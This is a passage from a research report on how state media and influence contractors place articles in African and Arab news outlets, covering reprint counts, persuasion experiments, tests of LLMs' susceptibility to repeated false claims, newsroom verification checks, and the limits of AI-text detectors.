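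Nobody appears to have measured how often newsrooms drop credits when they use AI. People were dropping credits long before chatbots, as Indonesian papers did with translated Chinese articles. After interviewing journalists in five countries south of the Sahara, Gondwe (2023) raised the concern in *CHATGPT and the Global South* that some would use ChatGPT to produce articles without proper attribution. DC Weekly's operators removed the source on purpose, but a tired sub-editor could do it by accident with the same tool.

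AI also doesn't gather news. A chatbot can translate a report into Lingala, but it can't attend the press conference, so a station that can't pay for Reuters still needs someone else's report to start from. State agencies are among the few international suppliers that give their reports away. Cheap translation could therefore spread those reports in languages the agencies don't publish in, at no cost to them.

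Journalists still have good reasons to use these tools. An editor in the Philippines told Radcliffe that AI had cut workflow by 30%, particularly in analysis and basic proofreading. With AI, a community journalist in Gondwe's study could write and publish a story while the electricity was on. Many reporters in the region moonlight to survive, and spending less time typing would leave them more time for reporting. A small outlet can also publish its own stories in English or French for readers abroad, which used to require a translator it couldn't afford.

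Fact-checking may benefit most from cheaper labour. In the earlier example, checking a free article would be worth the money if AI cut the cost from 5,000 francs to below 2,000. In 2024 the Nigerian fact-checking group FactCheckAfrica launched MyAIFactChecker, which works in seven local languages. Users type in a query and get an answer with the sources the software searched.

This helps with false claims more than with false authors. Software that looked up Dongobada would have found the same articles and profiles as an editor, and might well have reported that he was a military analyst. A checker also has to doubt something before asking the software about it. Some of the journalists Radcliffe surveyed don't use AI, and the reasons they gave most often were lack of knowledge, training and access.

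### Xinhua's workshop in Nairobi

Xinhua has offered some of that training. On 26 August 2025 its Africa bureau held a half-day workshop in Nairobi, partly online, on "The Rise of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Its Impact on Journalism". Nearly 100 editors and reporters from more than ten outlets in Kenya, Ethiopia, Botswana and elsewhere took part. Xinhua showed them how it uses AI at each stage, from gathering news to distributing it, and a professor from Renmin University in Beijing urged African media to adopt the technology.

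Lingua Sinica notes that Xinhua also presented the event as a way for media in the Global South to cooperate on AI and counter disinformation. Rosalia Omungo of the Kenya Editors' Guild said Chinese practice offered African media "a model to learn from". Patrick Vidija, an editor at the Standard, a Kenyan daily, called the training timely.

Xinhua wrote much of the coverage itself. The Standard's *Xinhua hosts workshop for journalists to shed light on AI-driven media transformation* (2025) and The Star's *Seminar held in Kenya to shed light on AI-driven media transformation* (2025) both ran under the agency's byline, so attentive readers in Kenya could see that Xinhua was reporting on its own event. Daily News, the Botswana government's news site, ran nearly the same text under the same headline as The Star, *Seminar held in Kenya to shed light on AI-driven media transformation* (2025). An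 editor at The Standard knew the workshop well enough to comment on it, but the paper still used the supplied article, presumably because it was free and finished.

Half a day is too short to teach anyone much, and there is no sign that participants changed their work afterwards. The course more likely built a relationship with the host, as the earlier trips to China did. The Thomson Reuters Foundation also offers such courses. It has added AI to them and in early 2025 was planning a newsroom programme in South Africa, Kenya, Tanzania, Argentina and Uruguay. An editor choosing between them should ask whether the trainer also wants the newsroom to run its articles, as Xinhua does.

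### How much wider?

People who think AI widens the channel can point to the number of sellers. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), C. Shawn Eib, who heads investigations at the disinformation-detection firm Alethea, said generative AI was lowering the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer influence services. This is plausible even where AI barely lowers the price of a paid article, because a firm that no longer needs to employ a French writer, a Spanish translator and a designer can take on small contracts that would once have lost money. The Iranian operation, Trolling Stone and Newstop Africa all showed signs of commercial contractors. But Percepto was in the same business before ChatGPT, and nobody has a count of such firms from that time to compare with a current one.

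Publication rates give a rough idea of what money can do that AI can't. The Iranian operators, who apparently paid no outlet, had six or seven articles a month published, counting copies. The Company recorded about 180 a month in Argentina and French-speaking West Africa alone. The two operations differed in size and aims, and the Company's staff had reason to pad its lists. But even if half the entries were false, the Company would have placed more than ten times as many articles as the Iranian operators.

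The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the claim. AI clearly lets operators publish more material on sites they control, and probably on more subjects. It makes unpaid opinion pieces much easier to attempt, and the Iranian case is a good example of operators taking advantage of this. In paid placement, it saves perhaps a tenth of the cost and some time, but the client's budget still sets the number of articles.

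The part about unpaid pieces may be too cautious, because researchers can see only the submissions that editors accepted. Opinion editors could settle this with fairly little work. A few dozen papers and syndicates such as PeaceVoice could count the unsolicited articles they received each year since 2021 from authors they had never met. A large rise after 2022 would show that more people were trying to get published. Checking a sample of the authors would then show how many of them exist.

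## How much is published, and does it change what readers think?

Counting the articles that strangers send to editors would measure how much material governments and their contractors offer. A government gains only if an editor publishes the article, people read it, and some of them change their minds. Researchers have counted publication fairly well and run some good experiments on persuasion, but they know very little about who reads placed articles.

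### Xinhua, AFP and Reuters in 30 countries

The largest count of published material covers January to May 2020, when COVID-19 gave China an urgent reason to get its version of events into foreign newspapers. For *Who set the narrative?*, Madrid-Morales (2021) collected more than 500,000 online articles in English and French about China or the virus, from outlets in 30 African countries and from Chinese, French, British and American media.

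Xinhua's English service put out an average of 225 stories a day about China, compared with 135 from Reuters, but African outlets reprinted few of Xinhua's stories. Madrid-Morales found 21,853 articles in African outlets that matched a foreign article almost word for word.

| Where the article first appeared | Share of the reprinted articles |
|---|---|
| France, mainly AFP | 63.8% |
| Britain, including Reuters and the BBC | 23.6% |
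| China, mainly Xinhua | 7.9% |
| United States | 4.7% |

African outlets therefore reprinted about eight French articles and three British ones for every Chinese one. The Chinese share was only 9.4% even for stories about China unrelated to the virus, where Xinhua should have its greatest advantage.

Price can't explain this, because many of these newsrooms could get Xinhua free or cheaply, and national agencies in Ghana and South Africa distribute its copy. Madrid-Morales suggests that many African journalists distrust Chinese media and feel closer to Western ways of working, partly because colonial powers controlled the press for so long. China's slow response to the first cases in Wuhan may have made the distrust worse.

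The result weakens the idea that any newsroom that can't afford an alternative will publish free copy, though the count is most likely to miss the poorest newsrooms. It covers only text published online, so it would miss a rural radio station that reads Xinhua stories aloud. Only about 400 of the 2,000 African sites on Madrid-Morales's list were in the database he searched.

The shares also varied widely between countries. In Kenya and Uganda, more than a tenth of the articles came from AFP, while Chinese text was most common in Sierra Leone, Egypt and the Republic of Congo.

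Madrid-Morales also looked for Chinese influence on the choice of subjects, using a statistical model that groups words into themes and estimates each theme's share of each country's coverage. The leading theme in China's English-language media, China's cooperation with the world, wasn't among the top seven in any of the 16 African countries with English-language coverage. Discrimination against Africans in the Chinese city of Guangzhou made up about 15% of Kenyan coverage and 22% of Gambian coverage, but only 2% of China's.

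Gambian coverage is less reassuring than that comparison suggests. A theme that Madrid-Morales labels "China is in control" made up 17% of it, more than twice the theme's share in China's own media. Gambian outlets seem to have run the most embarrassing story about China and one of the most flattering at the same time.

### How text matching works

To find the reprints, software turned each article into a list of word counts and compared pairs of lists using cosine similarity:

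cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times word i appears in the first and second articles. The score is 0 if the articles share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Madrid-Morales compared each foreign article with African ones from the following 48 hours and counted any pair scoring above 0.97. He chose that threshold because its results best matched those of a person who had checked a sample of 100 articles.

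The method works very well for near-identical copies and badly for anything else. If an editor changes "China sends vaccines to Zambia" to "Zambia receives vaccines from China", the new sentence shares three of its five words with the original and scores 0.6. The French version, "La Chine envoie des vaccins à la Zambie", shares no words with the original and scores 0, although a reader learns the same thing from all three.

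Cutting an article also lowers its score. If every word appeared only once, removing the last tenth would lower the score to √0.9, or about 0.949, already below the threshold. Real articles repeat words, so the same cut usually lowers the score less, but an editor who shortens and rephrases a Xinhua story can easily keep it from being counted.

The comparison between agencies is still fair if editors rewrite every agency's copy equally often. If they rewrite Xinhua's more, perhaps because they trust it less, the table understates its share. Madrid-Morales partly guarded against this by counting how many articles named each agency, since a credit can survive rewriting. Xinhua was still well behind on that count, named in 0.4% of articles, compared with 1.6% for Reuters and 1.5% for AFP.

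AI makes copied articles much harder to detect. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested a similar text-matching detector on 200 news articles. It recognised 92% of copies missing their credit, first line and final third. When three AI models rewrote the same articles while keeping the facts, it recognised none of the 600 rewrites. So as newsrooms adopt chatbots, a count like Madrid-Morales's could show a fall in their use of agency copy even if they use just as much.

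### Newer counts

Nobody seems to have repeated the 30-country count with later data. The closest follow-up, *The “Rise of the Rest” in global media* (Madrid-Morales and Wasserman, 2023), covers over 500,000 articles from about 1,200 sites in 40 African countries, published in two five-month periods in 2021 and 2022. It measures tone by subtracting the number of negative words near a country's name from the number of positive ones.

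Coverage of Russia became more negative after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Madrid-Morales and Wasserman think Russian accounts got little space because Western agencies supplied most of the war reporting. Tone is a crude measure of influence, though. Coverage of France was more positive in English-language media than in French-language media, partly because the English-language coverage included a lot of football, with words such as "champions" and "victory".

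Researchers are getting better at finding rewritten copy. *Rewrite the News* (2026) compares English articles from STA, Slovenia's press agency, with those of 15 foreign agencies in seven languages, and finds similar content in 52% of STA's articles. Most of the matches involved merging, summarising or paraphrasing, so a search for near-identical text would probably have missed them. Some of the overlap could come from two agencies covering the same event. The study doesn't cover African newspapers, but its method could be used to look for translated Xinhua stories in them.

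Researchers could also make a new count using *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026), which makes 1.36 billion news articles from August 2016 to April 2026 searchable by exact phrase. The archive keeps duplicates, so a researcher could search for a sentence from a Xinhua story and find sites that ran it unchanged. It over-represents outlets with machine-readable feeds, and it has collected fewer articles since 2023, possibly because publishers began blocking automated collection. No African country is among the 15 with the most articles.

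### What Arabic-language outlets took up

NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence looked for Chinese influence in Arabic-language news articles from December 2022 to June 2025 (Klekere, Bērziņa-Čerenkova and Cheng, *Assessing PRC Media Framing and Narratives in Arabic-Language Media Environments*, 2026). A Chinese state site, arabic.news.cn, published 13,751 articles about China on the selected subjects, while eight large Egyptian, Moroccan and pan-Arab outlets together published 6,453.

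Klekere and colleagues looked for themes by counting groups of keywords that appeared close together. An article could contain more than one theme. The table gives each theme's share of the China coverage on the Chinese site, on the pan-Arab broadcaster Al Jazeera and in the Egyptian daily Al-Masry Al-Youm.

| Theme | Chinese site | Al Jazeera | Al-Masry Al-Youm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and the Belt and Road | 26.3% | 28.2% | 21.1% |
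| Diplomacy and partnerships | 17.1% | 9.5% | 19.2% |
| Competition with the West | 7.4% | 56.2% | 21.5% |
| Mediation over Palestine | 1.5% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| "Shared destiny" and Chinese initiatives | 2.3% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

Arab outlets wrote readily about ports, railways and great-power rivalry but largely ignored China's more abstract slogans. Klekere and colleagues conclude that Chinese media are effective at presenting China as a development partner and partly effective at challenging the West.

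Both conclusions go further than the evidence. The study matched themes, but an Egyptian newspaper has its own reasons to cover a new railway in Egypt, and Al Jazeera would report on rivalry between Washington and Beijing even if the Chinese site didn't exist. Klekere and colleagues call the second effort only partly effective because they accept that criticism of the West was already common in Arab media, but the same objection applies to the first effort.

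The monthly figures are a better test, and they suggest that Arab editors were following events much more than China's output. In October 2023 the Chinese site published 216 articles on infrastructure, its highest total, while the pan-Arab outlets published 21, about half as many as the month before. In April 2025, as the tariff war between the United States and China escalated, the pan-Arab outlets published 156 articles on competition with the West and the Chinese site published 47.

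### Who reads it

Few Africans get news directly from Chinese or Russian state outlets. In late 2022 Madrid-Morales and Wasserman surveyed about 4,600 people online in Angola, Ethiopia, South Africa and Zambia, most of them urban and under 45. In every country except Angola, more than 40% had used the BBC for news in the previous week. About 10% of respondents in Ethiopia had used China's CGTN, compared with around 5% in the other three countries. Russia's RT also had a very small following.

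Audiences also tend to distrust these outlets. For *How Influential Are Chinese Media in Africa?*, Wasserman and Madrid-Morales held seven focus groups with media students in Kenya and South Africa. The students had mostly negative attitudes towards China, and Chinese media had little effect on their news habits, though media students are probably more critical than most readers. Semafor reported in March 2026 that China's long campaign to expand its media in Africa had largely failed, even as its investment made the country more popular there. That popularity therefore isn't evidence that Chinese media persuade people.

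These surveys miss the readers whom placement is meant to reach, because someone who reads a Xinhua story in the Cape Times would tell a pollster that they read the Cape Times. Public estimates of website traffic don't show how many people read these stories either, because they usually cover whole sites. Egypt's Youm7 had 34.4 million visits in September 2025, but in the Arabic study it had published only 137 articles about China in 31 months, and nobody outside the company knows how many visitors opened any of them. Publishers could get readership figures from their own traffic records, and an outlet that has removed a planted article has little commercial reason to keep that article's figures secret.

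### Can it persuade people who do read it?

State media can change people's answers in an experiment. *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in 19 countries on six continents. Participants saw real messages from the Chinese government's media, American ones, or both, while a control group watched nature videos. The Diplomat (2024) gives the share who preferred China's system to America's.

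| Preferred the Chinese | After nature videos | After Chinese messages | After both countries' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political system | 16% | 54% | 32% |
| Economic model | 30% | 58% | 40% |

These are very large changes for a short experiment. Domino Theory, a news site, reports that the messages worked best in Africa and Latin America. But the percentages make the shift look more dramatic than it was. The average participant moved from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one, so many people probably started near the middle, where a small change was enough to switch sides. CSIS, a Washington think tank, also points out that opinion strongly favoured the United States at first, which left a lot of room for movement.

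The experiment shows what happens when people watch, but outside it most people don't. *Foreign influencer operations* (Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that the people CGTN persuades most are the least likely to choose to watch it. Placing its content in other outlets could get around that problem by reaching people who came for something else.

Incerti and colleagues tested whether a message's effect depends on who delivers it. They built a copy of TikTok and had about 8,600 Americans use it for four minutes. Some feeds included videos by pro-China influencers, some included videos from Chinese state media, and the rest had only unrelated videos. The influencer videos made viewers more favourable to China, while the state media videos made them less favourable. Viewers who could skip videos watched both kinds at about equal rates.

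This suggests that hiding or changing the source may help persuade viewers, but the two sets of videos also differed in content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a label. Incerti and colleagues think the message mattered too, because the most effective influencer videos praised China's advanced economy. A cleaner test would show people in Kenya or Peru the same article with a Xinhua credit, a "sponsored" label or a local byline, then ask what they believed and whether they noticed the source.

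The strongest evidence on newspapers comes from Taiwan. The China Times group became much friendlier to Beijing after a businessman with large interests in China bought it in 2008. Before the January 2020 election, Kao paid people to read the group's political news for two weeks and tracked their browsing (*How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters*, 2026). For comparison, other participants read its entertainment news.

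Of the participants who hadn't planned to vote for Beijing's preferred candidate, Han Kuo-yu, 15.9% shifted measurably towards him. Most of the movement came from voters with no party affiliation and those already friendly to China. People who were sceptical of China either didn't react or reacted against the coverage. Han lost the election by 57.1% to 38.6%.

Kao's participants read a whole outlet's slanted coverage, with daily reminders, during a campaign. Someone who sees one planted column among a hundred ordinary articles gets a tiny fraction of that exposure, so most placements could probably achieve far less than 15.9%. The difference between voters may apply more widely. Kao suggests that Chinese influence operations have a better chance in Latin America and Africa than in rich countries, where more people already dislike China.

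The DC Weekly experiment used text closer to a planted article and moved readers towards the articles' claims, but all the readers were Americans.

Readers probably can't protect themselves by spotting invented stories. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025) asked 89 people, 56 of them South African, to rate twenty articles from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). Ten were real South African articles and ten were versions that GPT-4o had falsified. The South Africans were better than the other participants at recognising real news and worse at recognising fakes.

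When their results are converted back to average ratings, South Africans gave the fakes 3.49 and the real articles 3.41. The other participants gave them 3.19 and 2.92. Both groups found the fakes slightly more believable, and South Africans rated both kinds of article higher than the others did. The sample was small and young, but it offers no sign that knowing a country helps people notice false news about it.

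### What Argentina can and can't show

The Company's 250 or so articles in Argentina look like a natural test because they had clear political aims. They attacked President Milei, but his party came first in the October 2025 midterm elections. Argentina and Chile also didn't fall out over the invented sabotage team.

That is a failure by the Company's own aims, but the articles may still have persuaded some readers. Suppose each article had 2,000 readers, with no overlap between articles, and changed the minds of 2% of them. Both numbers are guesses. The campaign would then have persuaded 10,000 people, about 0.03% of Argentina's roughly 36 million voters. An effect that small could not be detected in an election result, and nobody knows whether Milei's party would have done slightly better without the campaign.

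The articles were also a very small part of what Argentines could read. The Infini-News archive holds 24 million articles from the country over 117 months, an average of about a million every five months. The Company's 250 articles would be about one in 4,000 of those, and probably a smaller share of everything published, because the archive is incomplete.

Apparent successes are just as hard to interpret. In February 2025 Argentina abstained on a United Nations resolution supporting Ukraine, though it had voted for such resolutions earlier in the war. Milei's close alliance with Donald Trump, whose government voted against the resolution, explains the abstention far better than a few hundred articles do, but the Company's staff could have claimed it as a victory.

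A category 4 rating on the Breakout Scale wouldn't show whether the material changed readers' minds either, because it means only that a mainstream outlet ran it. To measure persuasion, researchers would need to survey similar people who had and hadn't seen the articles, preferably both before and after publication.

### Stories that never appear

Foreign influence can also keep stories out of the news, an effect that can't be measured by counting published articles. Kao notes that the China Times discouraged its journalists from covering sensitive subjects such as human rights abuses. Journalists elsewhere who hope for another trip to China may drop such stories without being asked.

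The 2020 data offer some evidence against widespread self-censorship. Discrimination against Africans in Guangzhou was among the seven leading themes in nine of the 16 English-language countries, and it came first in Ghana, whose national agency distributes Xinhua. It wasn't among the top seven in Sierra Leone, Egypt or the Republic of Congo, the three places where Chinese text did best. That could be a sign of self-censorship, but the theme was also missing from the top seven in South Africa and Nigeria, which have lively presses.

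A better test would track how often individual outlets covered a subject that embarrasses China before and after they signed with Xinhua, and compare them with similar outlets that never signed. It would still miss stories that journalists considered and dropped, unless the journalists were willing to talk about them.

### Copies that look like confirmation

A published article can also have effects long after its first readers have forgotten it. It stays online, other sites copy it, and someone who searches for the claim years later may find several outlets that seem to agree.

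Copying is a normal part of the news business. Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. Of the 150 matched pairs they labelled, 52 came from news agencies, 40 were shared between outlets with the same owner, 22 were syndicated, and 27 were false matches. People who understand the news business count ten papers carrying the same Reuters story as one source.

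AI models often don't make that adjustment. Metales and colleagues gave four models short news reports containing 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows how often the models accepted them as true.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they were one wire story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
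| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Two of the models went from rejecting most of the lies to accepting most of them just because the same text appeared under three outlets' names. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave weight to the note, but without it accepted every lie that came in three different wordings. Planted stories usually circulate without such a note, and an operator can use a chatbot to reword them in seconds.

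The models usually rejected false claims that contradicted information they already had. After seeing three identical copies, phi4 accepted 24% of these claims and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 16%. The models had no other information about the invented people, so they accepted true and false claims about them at nearly the same rate. Obscure subjects, such as a little-known local official or posters that supposedly appeared on a street in Abidjan, are therefore the most vulnerable to false claims.

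The model accepts far fewer lies when copies are grouped before it sees them. In a test on 15,084 real articles with claims inserted, phi4 accepted 57–67% of the lies when it saw every version, but 9% when it saw only one report from each group of copies. It accepted 14% when the copies were AI rewrites, which a separate test based on names could link, and 34% when the rewrites also contained invented details. Grouping also made the model reject somewhat more true claims, and it doesn't work if several outlets agree to publish the same lie without copying one another.

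The models in these tests are small or no longer current, and they judged reports that the researchers gave them. A commercial chatbot that searches the web also has to find and choose the articles, so the percentages don't show how often it would repeat a planted claim. Researchers could test that with stories whose history is known, such as the claims about a sabotage team sent to Chile or secret American aid to Orania. The Orania story would be especially useful because the Sunday Independent retracted it, and a chatbot might find the surviving copies but not the retraction.

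## What can a small newsroom check before it publishes?

The Sunday Independent retracted the Orania story but couldn't recall the copies. A planted article is much easier to stop before it is published. Less than an hour of checking would have exposed many of the invented authors found so far.

### Six checks, cheapest first

The times below are estimates. An editor can stop at the first check the author fails.

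| Check | Editor's time (estimated) | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in writing who wrote the article and who is paying anyone for it | 2 minutes | A client nobody has bothered to hide | Anyone willing to lie |
| Look for the name in published lists of false bylines | 3 minutes | A persona someone has already exposed | A new name |
| Search the web for two or three distinctive sentences | 3 minutes | Copied text, or the same text under another name | New or AI-rewritten text |
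| Run a reverse image search on the portrait, then on a mirrored copy | 5 minutes | A stolen photograph | An AI-generated face |
| Email the claimed university or employer at an address from its own website | 10 minutes, plus days of waiting | False credentials | An "independent analyst" who claims no employer |
| Call the author, preferably by video, and discuss the article | 20 minutes | A name with nobody behind it | A hired stand-in, or a real writer with a secret client |

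The six checks together take 43 minutes. At the Central African wage used earlier, 3,000 francs for an assumed eight-hour day, that costs about 270 francs plus the call. The earlier example allowed 5,000 francs for checking, which was probably too much for an opinion piece. At 270 francs, even a free article is worth checking, but an editor who expects to receive a 50,000-franc fee still has a reason not to check.

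The lists of suspect names are scattered among reports by AFP, OpenAI, Graphika and others, and readers must fill in a form to get Graphika's full report. Six of the names Graphika found also belong to real experts, so a match isn't proof and should lead to a phone call to the expert. The lists also help only if editors consult them. Nigeria's Vanguard republished Code for Africa's investigation of Manuel Godsin, but it had also run his work and that of another invented author, João Fabunmi. Vanguard took the articles down after the investigators got in touch.

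### One article, worked through

Suppose that in early 2023 an editor received an unsolicited opinion piece on Bangladesh and China from Doreen Chowdhury, a doctoral researcher at the University of Groningen. The submission is imaginary, but Chowdhury's byline appeared on at least 60 articles. It was one of the 35 names in AFP's investigation of pro-government articles about Bangladesh, which Prothom Alo carried as *Fake experts drive disinformation before Bangladesh polls*.

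She wouldn't have been on any list, because AFP hadn't published yet. A search for sentences from her articles might have found nothing. But her photograph showed an Indian actor, and the University of Groningen had no record of her. When AFP wrote to the email address under the articles, someone answered that the name was an "alias to avoid security concerns" and wouldn't give a real one. Either an image search or a query to the university would have exposed her, and a request for a call probably would have too.

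"We trusted the credentials," said Mubin S Khan, feature editor of Dhaka's Business Standard, which was fooled. Aasha Mehreen Amin, joint editor of another paper that was fooled, writes in The Daily Star's *Independent media's latest stink bomb* that impressive credentials, earlier articles in well-known outlets and a believable profile had seemed enough.

A more careful forger would pass more of the checks. In February 2025 the Bangladeshi research group Dismislab invented a writer, Sarah Sunehra Zaman, with an AI-generated portrait and a false fellowship at the Center for Genocide Studies. It used ChatGPT to write an article accusing the United Nations of bias and included three claims that fact-checkers had already debunked. *How IPD lets ghost authors publish almost anything on Bangladesh*, by Abrar and Aman, describes how the American online magazine International Policy Digest published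 the article eight days later with a new headline. The image search would have found nothing, but one email to the centre would have exposed her. The magazine's editor said it relied on trust and had nearly 3,000 contributors. The magazine didn't run a second fake article that Dismislab sent, so the test doesn't show how often fakes get through.

Dongobada would have been harder still to check, because his creators had mirrored his photograph and given him no university for an editor to ask. A phone call would have been the best check. A client could hire someone to answer, and the Institute for Security Studies warns that AI avatars already pose as journalists, so the editor should do more than confirm that someone picks up. One magazine editor found a good way to do this by accident while corresponding with "Margaux Blanchard", a freelancer whose articles Wired and Business Insider had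 published. The editor invented an example of the kind of person she might interview, and Blanchard promised to interview that person, according to Tobitt in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*.

Wired discovered the problem only when Blanchard couldn't supply the details its payment system needed and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. A small paper that doesn't pay for opinion pieces doesn't have that safeguard. If a client is paying the paper, it could ask for an invoice address and a transfer in the client's own name. A middleman might refuse, which would be a warning sign.

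Identity checks don't work against a real writer with a secret client. In the Columbia Journalism Review, a former journalist describes writing opinion pieces for major newspapers under his clients' names, including that of the Zimbabwean opposition leader Morgan Tsvangirai. An editor who phoned Tsvangirai's office would have learned that he existed and stood by the article. The only check that might work is an email asking who wrote the article and who paid for it. The writer can lie in reply, but the newsroom would then have a record of the lie and useful evidence of its own good faith. In Chad, the charges against Olivier Monodji and his colleagues fell after they showed that they had acted in good faith.

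Some honest writers also need false names. An editor can print a pen name if the editor knows who the author is, has a good reason to hide the author's identity, and tells readers that the name is invented. Amin suggests a stricter rule, that papers publish only writers they know or who are recommended by reliable contacts. She admits that this would leave less room for new voices. It also would not have stopped the Hoskins column, which came from a trusted supplier.

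### Rules for copy with a declared source

An outlet that openly takes foreign copy already knows the supplier, so it needs different rules. Five would cover most of the problems. The Brazilian Senate's 2006 agreement with Xinhua meets some of these rules.

| Rule | The Senate's agreement |
|---|---|
| A label above the text says that an outside body supplied or paid for it | Partly: it requires a credit, but not a prominent one |
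| The byline names the foreign source and its owner | Partly: users must name the source |
| The outlet has no duty to publish | Yes |
| The outlet may edit | No: items must run in full |
| Anyone can read the agreement | Yes |

"Xinhua, owned by the Chinese state" is only five words longer than "Xinhua" and helps readers who have never heard of the agency. Of these rules, suppliers are most likely to resist the right to edit, sometimes for good reason, since a careless cut can reverse a story's meaning. Adding "edited by" and the paper's name would let readers know who was responsible for the cuts.

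South Africa's Press Council has had to decide how clear a label must be. The version of its code in force until September 2022 required members to keep editorial material "clearly distinct" from advertising and to show when an outside organisation had helped pay for newsgathering.

In the Press Council's *Mr Simon Pamphilon vs Sunday Times* (2019), a journalism lecturer complained about a page of articles praising the Gauteng provincial government. The page had a banner reading "Brought to you by the Gauteng Provincial Government", but its body type and highlighted statistics resembled those on news pages. The ombud, Pippa Green, dismissed the complaint because the banner, the "Special Reporter" bylines and the lack of a "News" flag were just enough to distinguish the page from news, though she thought some readers might have been deceived.

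Two years later the paper went too far when it ran a page that the South African Liquor Brand Owners Association had paid for, with two articles by the paper's own staff, under the banner "Editorial Partnership". A note in small print at the bottom mentioned the payment. The Press Council's *Appeal Hearing Decision* found the label too vague, suggested familiar terms such as "Advertorial" or "Paid for by", and ordered an apology. It also ruled that such poor labelling can itself give readers reason to doubt a paper's independence, even though the complainant hadn't challenged the articles under the code's other sections.

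A third Press Council ruling, *Simon Pamphilon vs The Herald*, is the closest to the placements described earlier. The paper had put the byline "Motoring reporter" on text that the company Motorpress had apparently produced. Green called that "unacceptable" and ordered an apology. The South African did something similar when it ran a Godsin article under its campaign manager's name.

These rulings all concern domestic clients, and the two clauses apply only to advertising or paid content. An unpaid column by an invented author, or a free Xinhua story without a credit, may not break either clause. But Kenya's Media Council rebuked the Kenya Broadcasting Corporation over unattributed Chinese stories, so a council can act on such copy.

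Rulings may also have little effect on a determined publisher. GroundUp's *Ombud finds IOL breached press code* (2024) reports a complaint about a news item that IOL, Independent Media's website, had made from a press statement by its main shareholder. The ombud ruled against IOL and called its failure to offer a right of reply to the journalists it attacked "a glaring oversight". Independent Media published Godsin's Orania article the following September. The ruling dealt with a different fault, but it evidently didn't make the group careful about outside copy.

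### Can software spot the fakes?

An editor worried about ChatGPT might buy a detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. The best detectors are now very accurate on English text written entirely by a person or entirely by AI. In tests by Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), reported in *Frontier models need only one text*, the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human-written English texts and caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Checking an article of average length with Pangram costs about 38 cents. Asking a general model, GPT-6.1 Sol, costs less than three cents and works about as well.

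Most submissions are harder to classify, because people have AI improve their drafts and propagandists have AI rewrite existing articles. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that Pangram labelled between 26.5% and 45.2% of AI-rewritten scientific abstracts, depending on the field, as fully human. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram flagged 64–80% of human abstracts after light AI editing, while its rival GPTZero flagged 38–49%. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different rewriting instructions and definitions, but an editor looking at a single article wouldn't know which kind of error to expect.

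Detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles and found that they classified 118 differently. In most of those cases, Pangram labeled the article AI and GPTZero labeled it human.

AI detectors are less reliable outside English. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2025), light AI polishing of human-written Arabic articles raised the share that Originality.AI, a commercial detector, mislabeled as AI-written from 8% to as much as 88%. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), another detector, Binoculars, caught only about 15% of the non-English AI text in a multilingual benchmark.

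Free AI-text detectors can falsely accuse many honest writers. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) tested five popular detectors on Kazakh passages published before ChatGPT existed. One flagged 81.4% of them. Another flagged none, but it also missed all the machine-written text. Ozaman calculates that if 5% of submissions were machine-written, 93–97% of those flagged by two of these tools would be the work of honest writers.

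Some African languages have purpose-built tools. In *Who Wrote This?*, Sani, Soy and colleagues (2025) trained a detector for Hausa, which over 100 million people speak, and it was right 99.23% of the time. They used 2,586 articles from seven news outlets and an equal number that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote from the same headlines. They didn't test it on opinion pieces, other models or AI translations, and a planted article in Hausa could be all three. Detectors may do much worse on models they weren't trained on. Ozaman's own Kazakh detector caught 85.2% of text from the AI models it was trained on but only 61.3% from two models built for Kazakh.

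Suppose a paper gets 100 English submissions a month, five from invented authors using AI and 95 from real writers, 38 of whom had AI lightly edit their drafts. If Pangram flags 64–80% of those 38, as it did with the abstracts, it will flag 24 to 30 real writers. Even if it also caught all five fakes, rejecting everything it flags would mean turning away about five or six real writers for every fake. Many would be people writing in their second or third language, who have the most to gain from AI editing. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test in which older detectors misclassified more than half of a set of English essays that non-native speakers had written without AI. Having ChatGPT improve the vocabulary made the essays less likely to be flagged.

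Even an accurate AI detector wouldn't show an editor who is speaking and for whom. A real economist might use ChatGPT to fix her French. Dongobada's early articles predate ChatGPT, and the International Burke Institute stole most of its articles from real scholars, so a detector could have classified both as human-written. When Wired became suspicious of Blanchard's article, it tried two detection tools, and both rated it as probably written by a person.

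An AI detector still has a modest use in English, where the best ones hardly ever flag text that a person wrote unaided. If a contributor says he wrote every word and the detector flags his text, an editor has good reason to call him but not enough to reject him.

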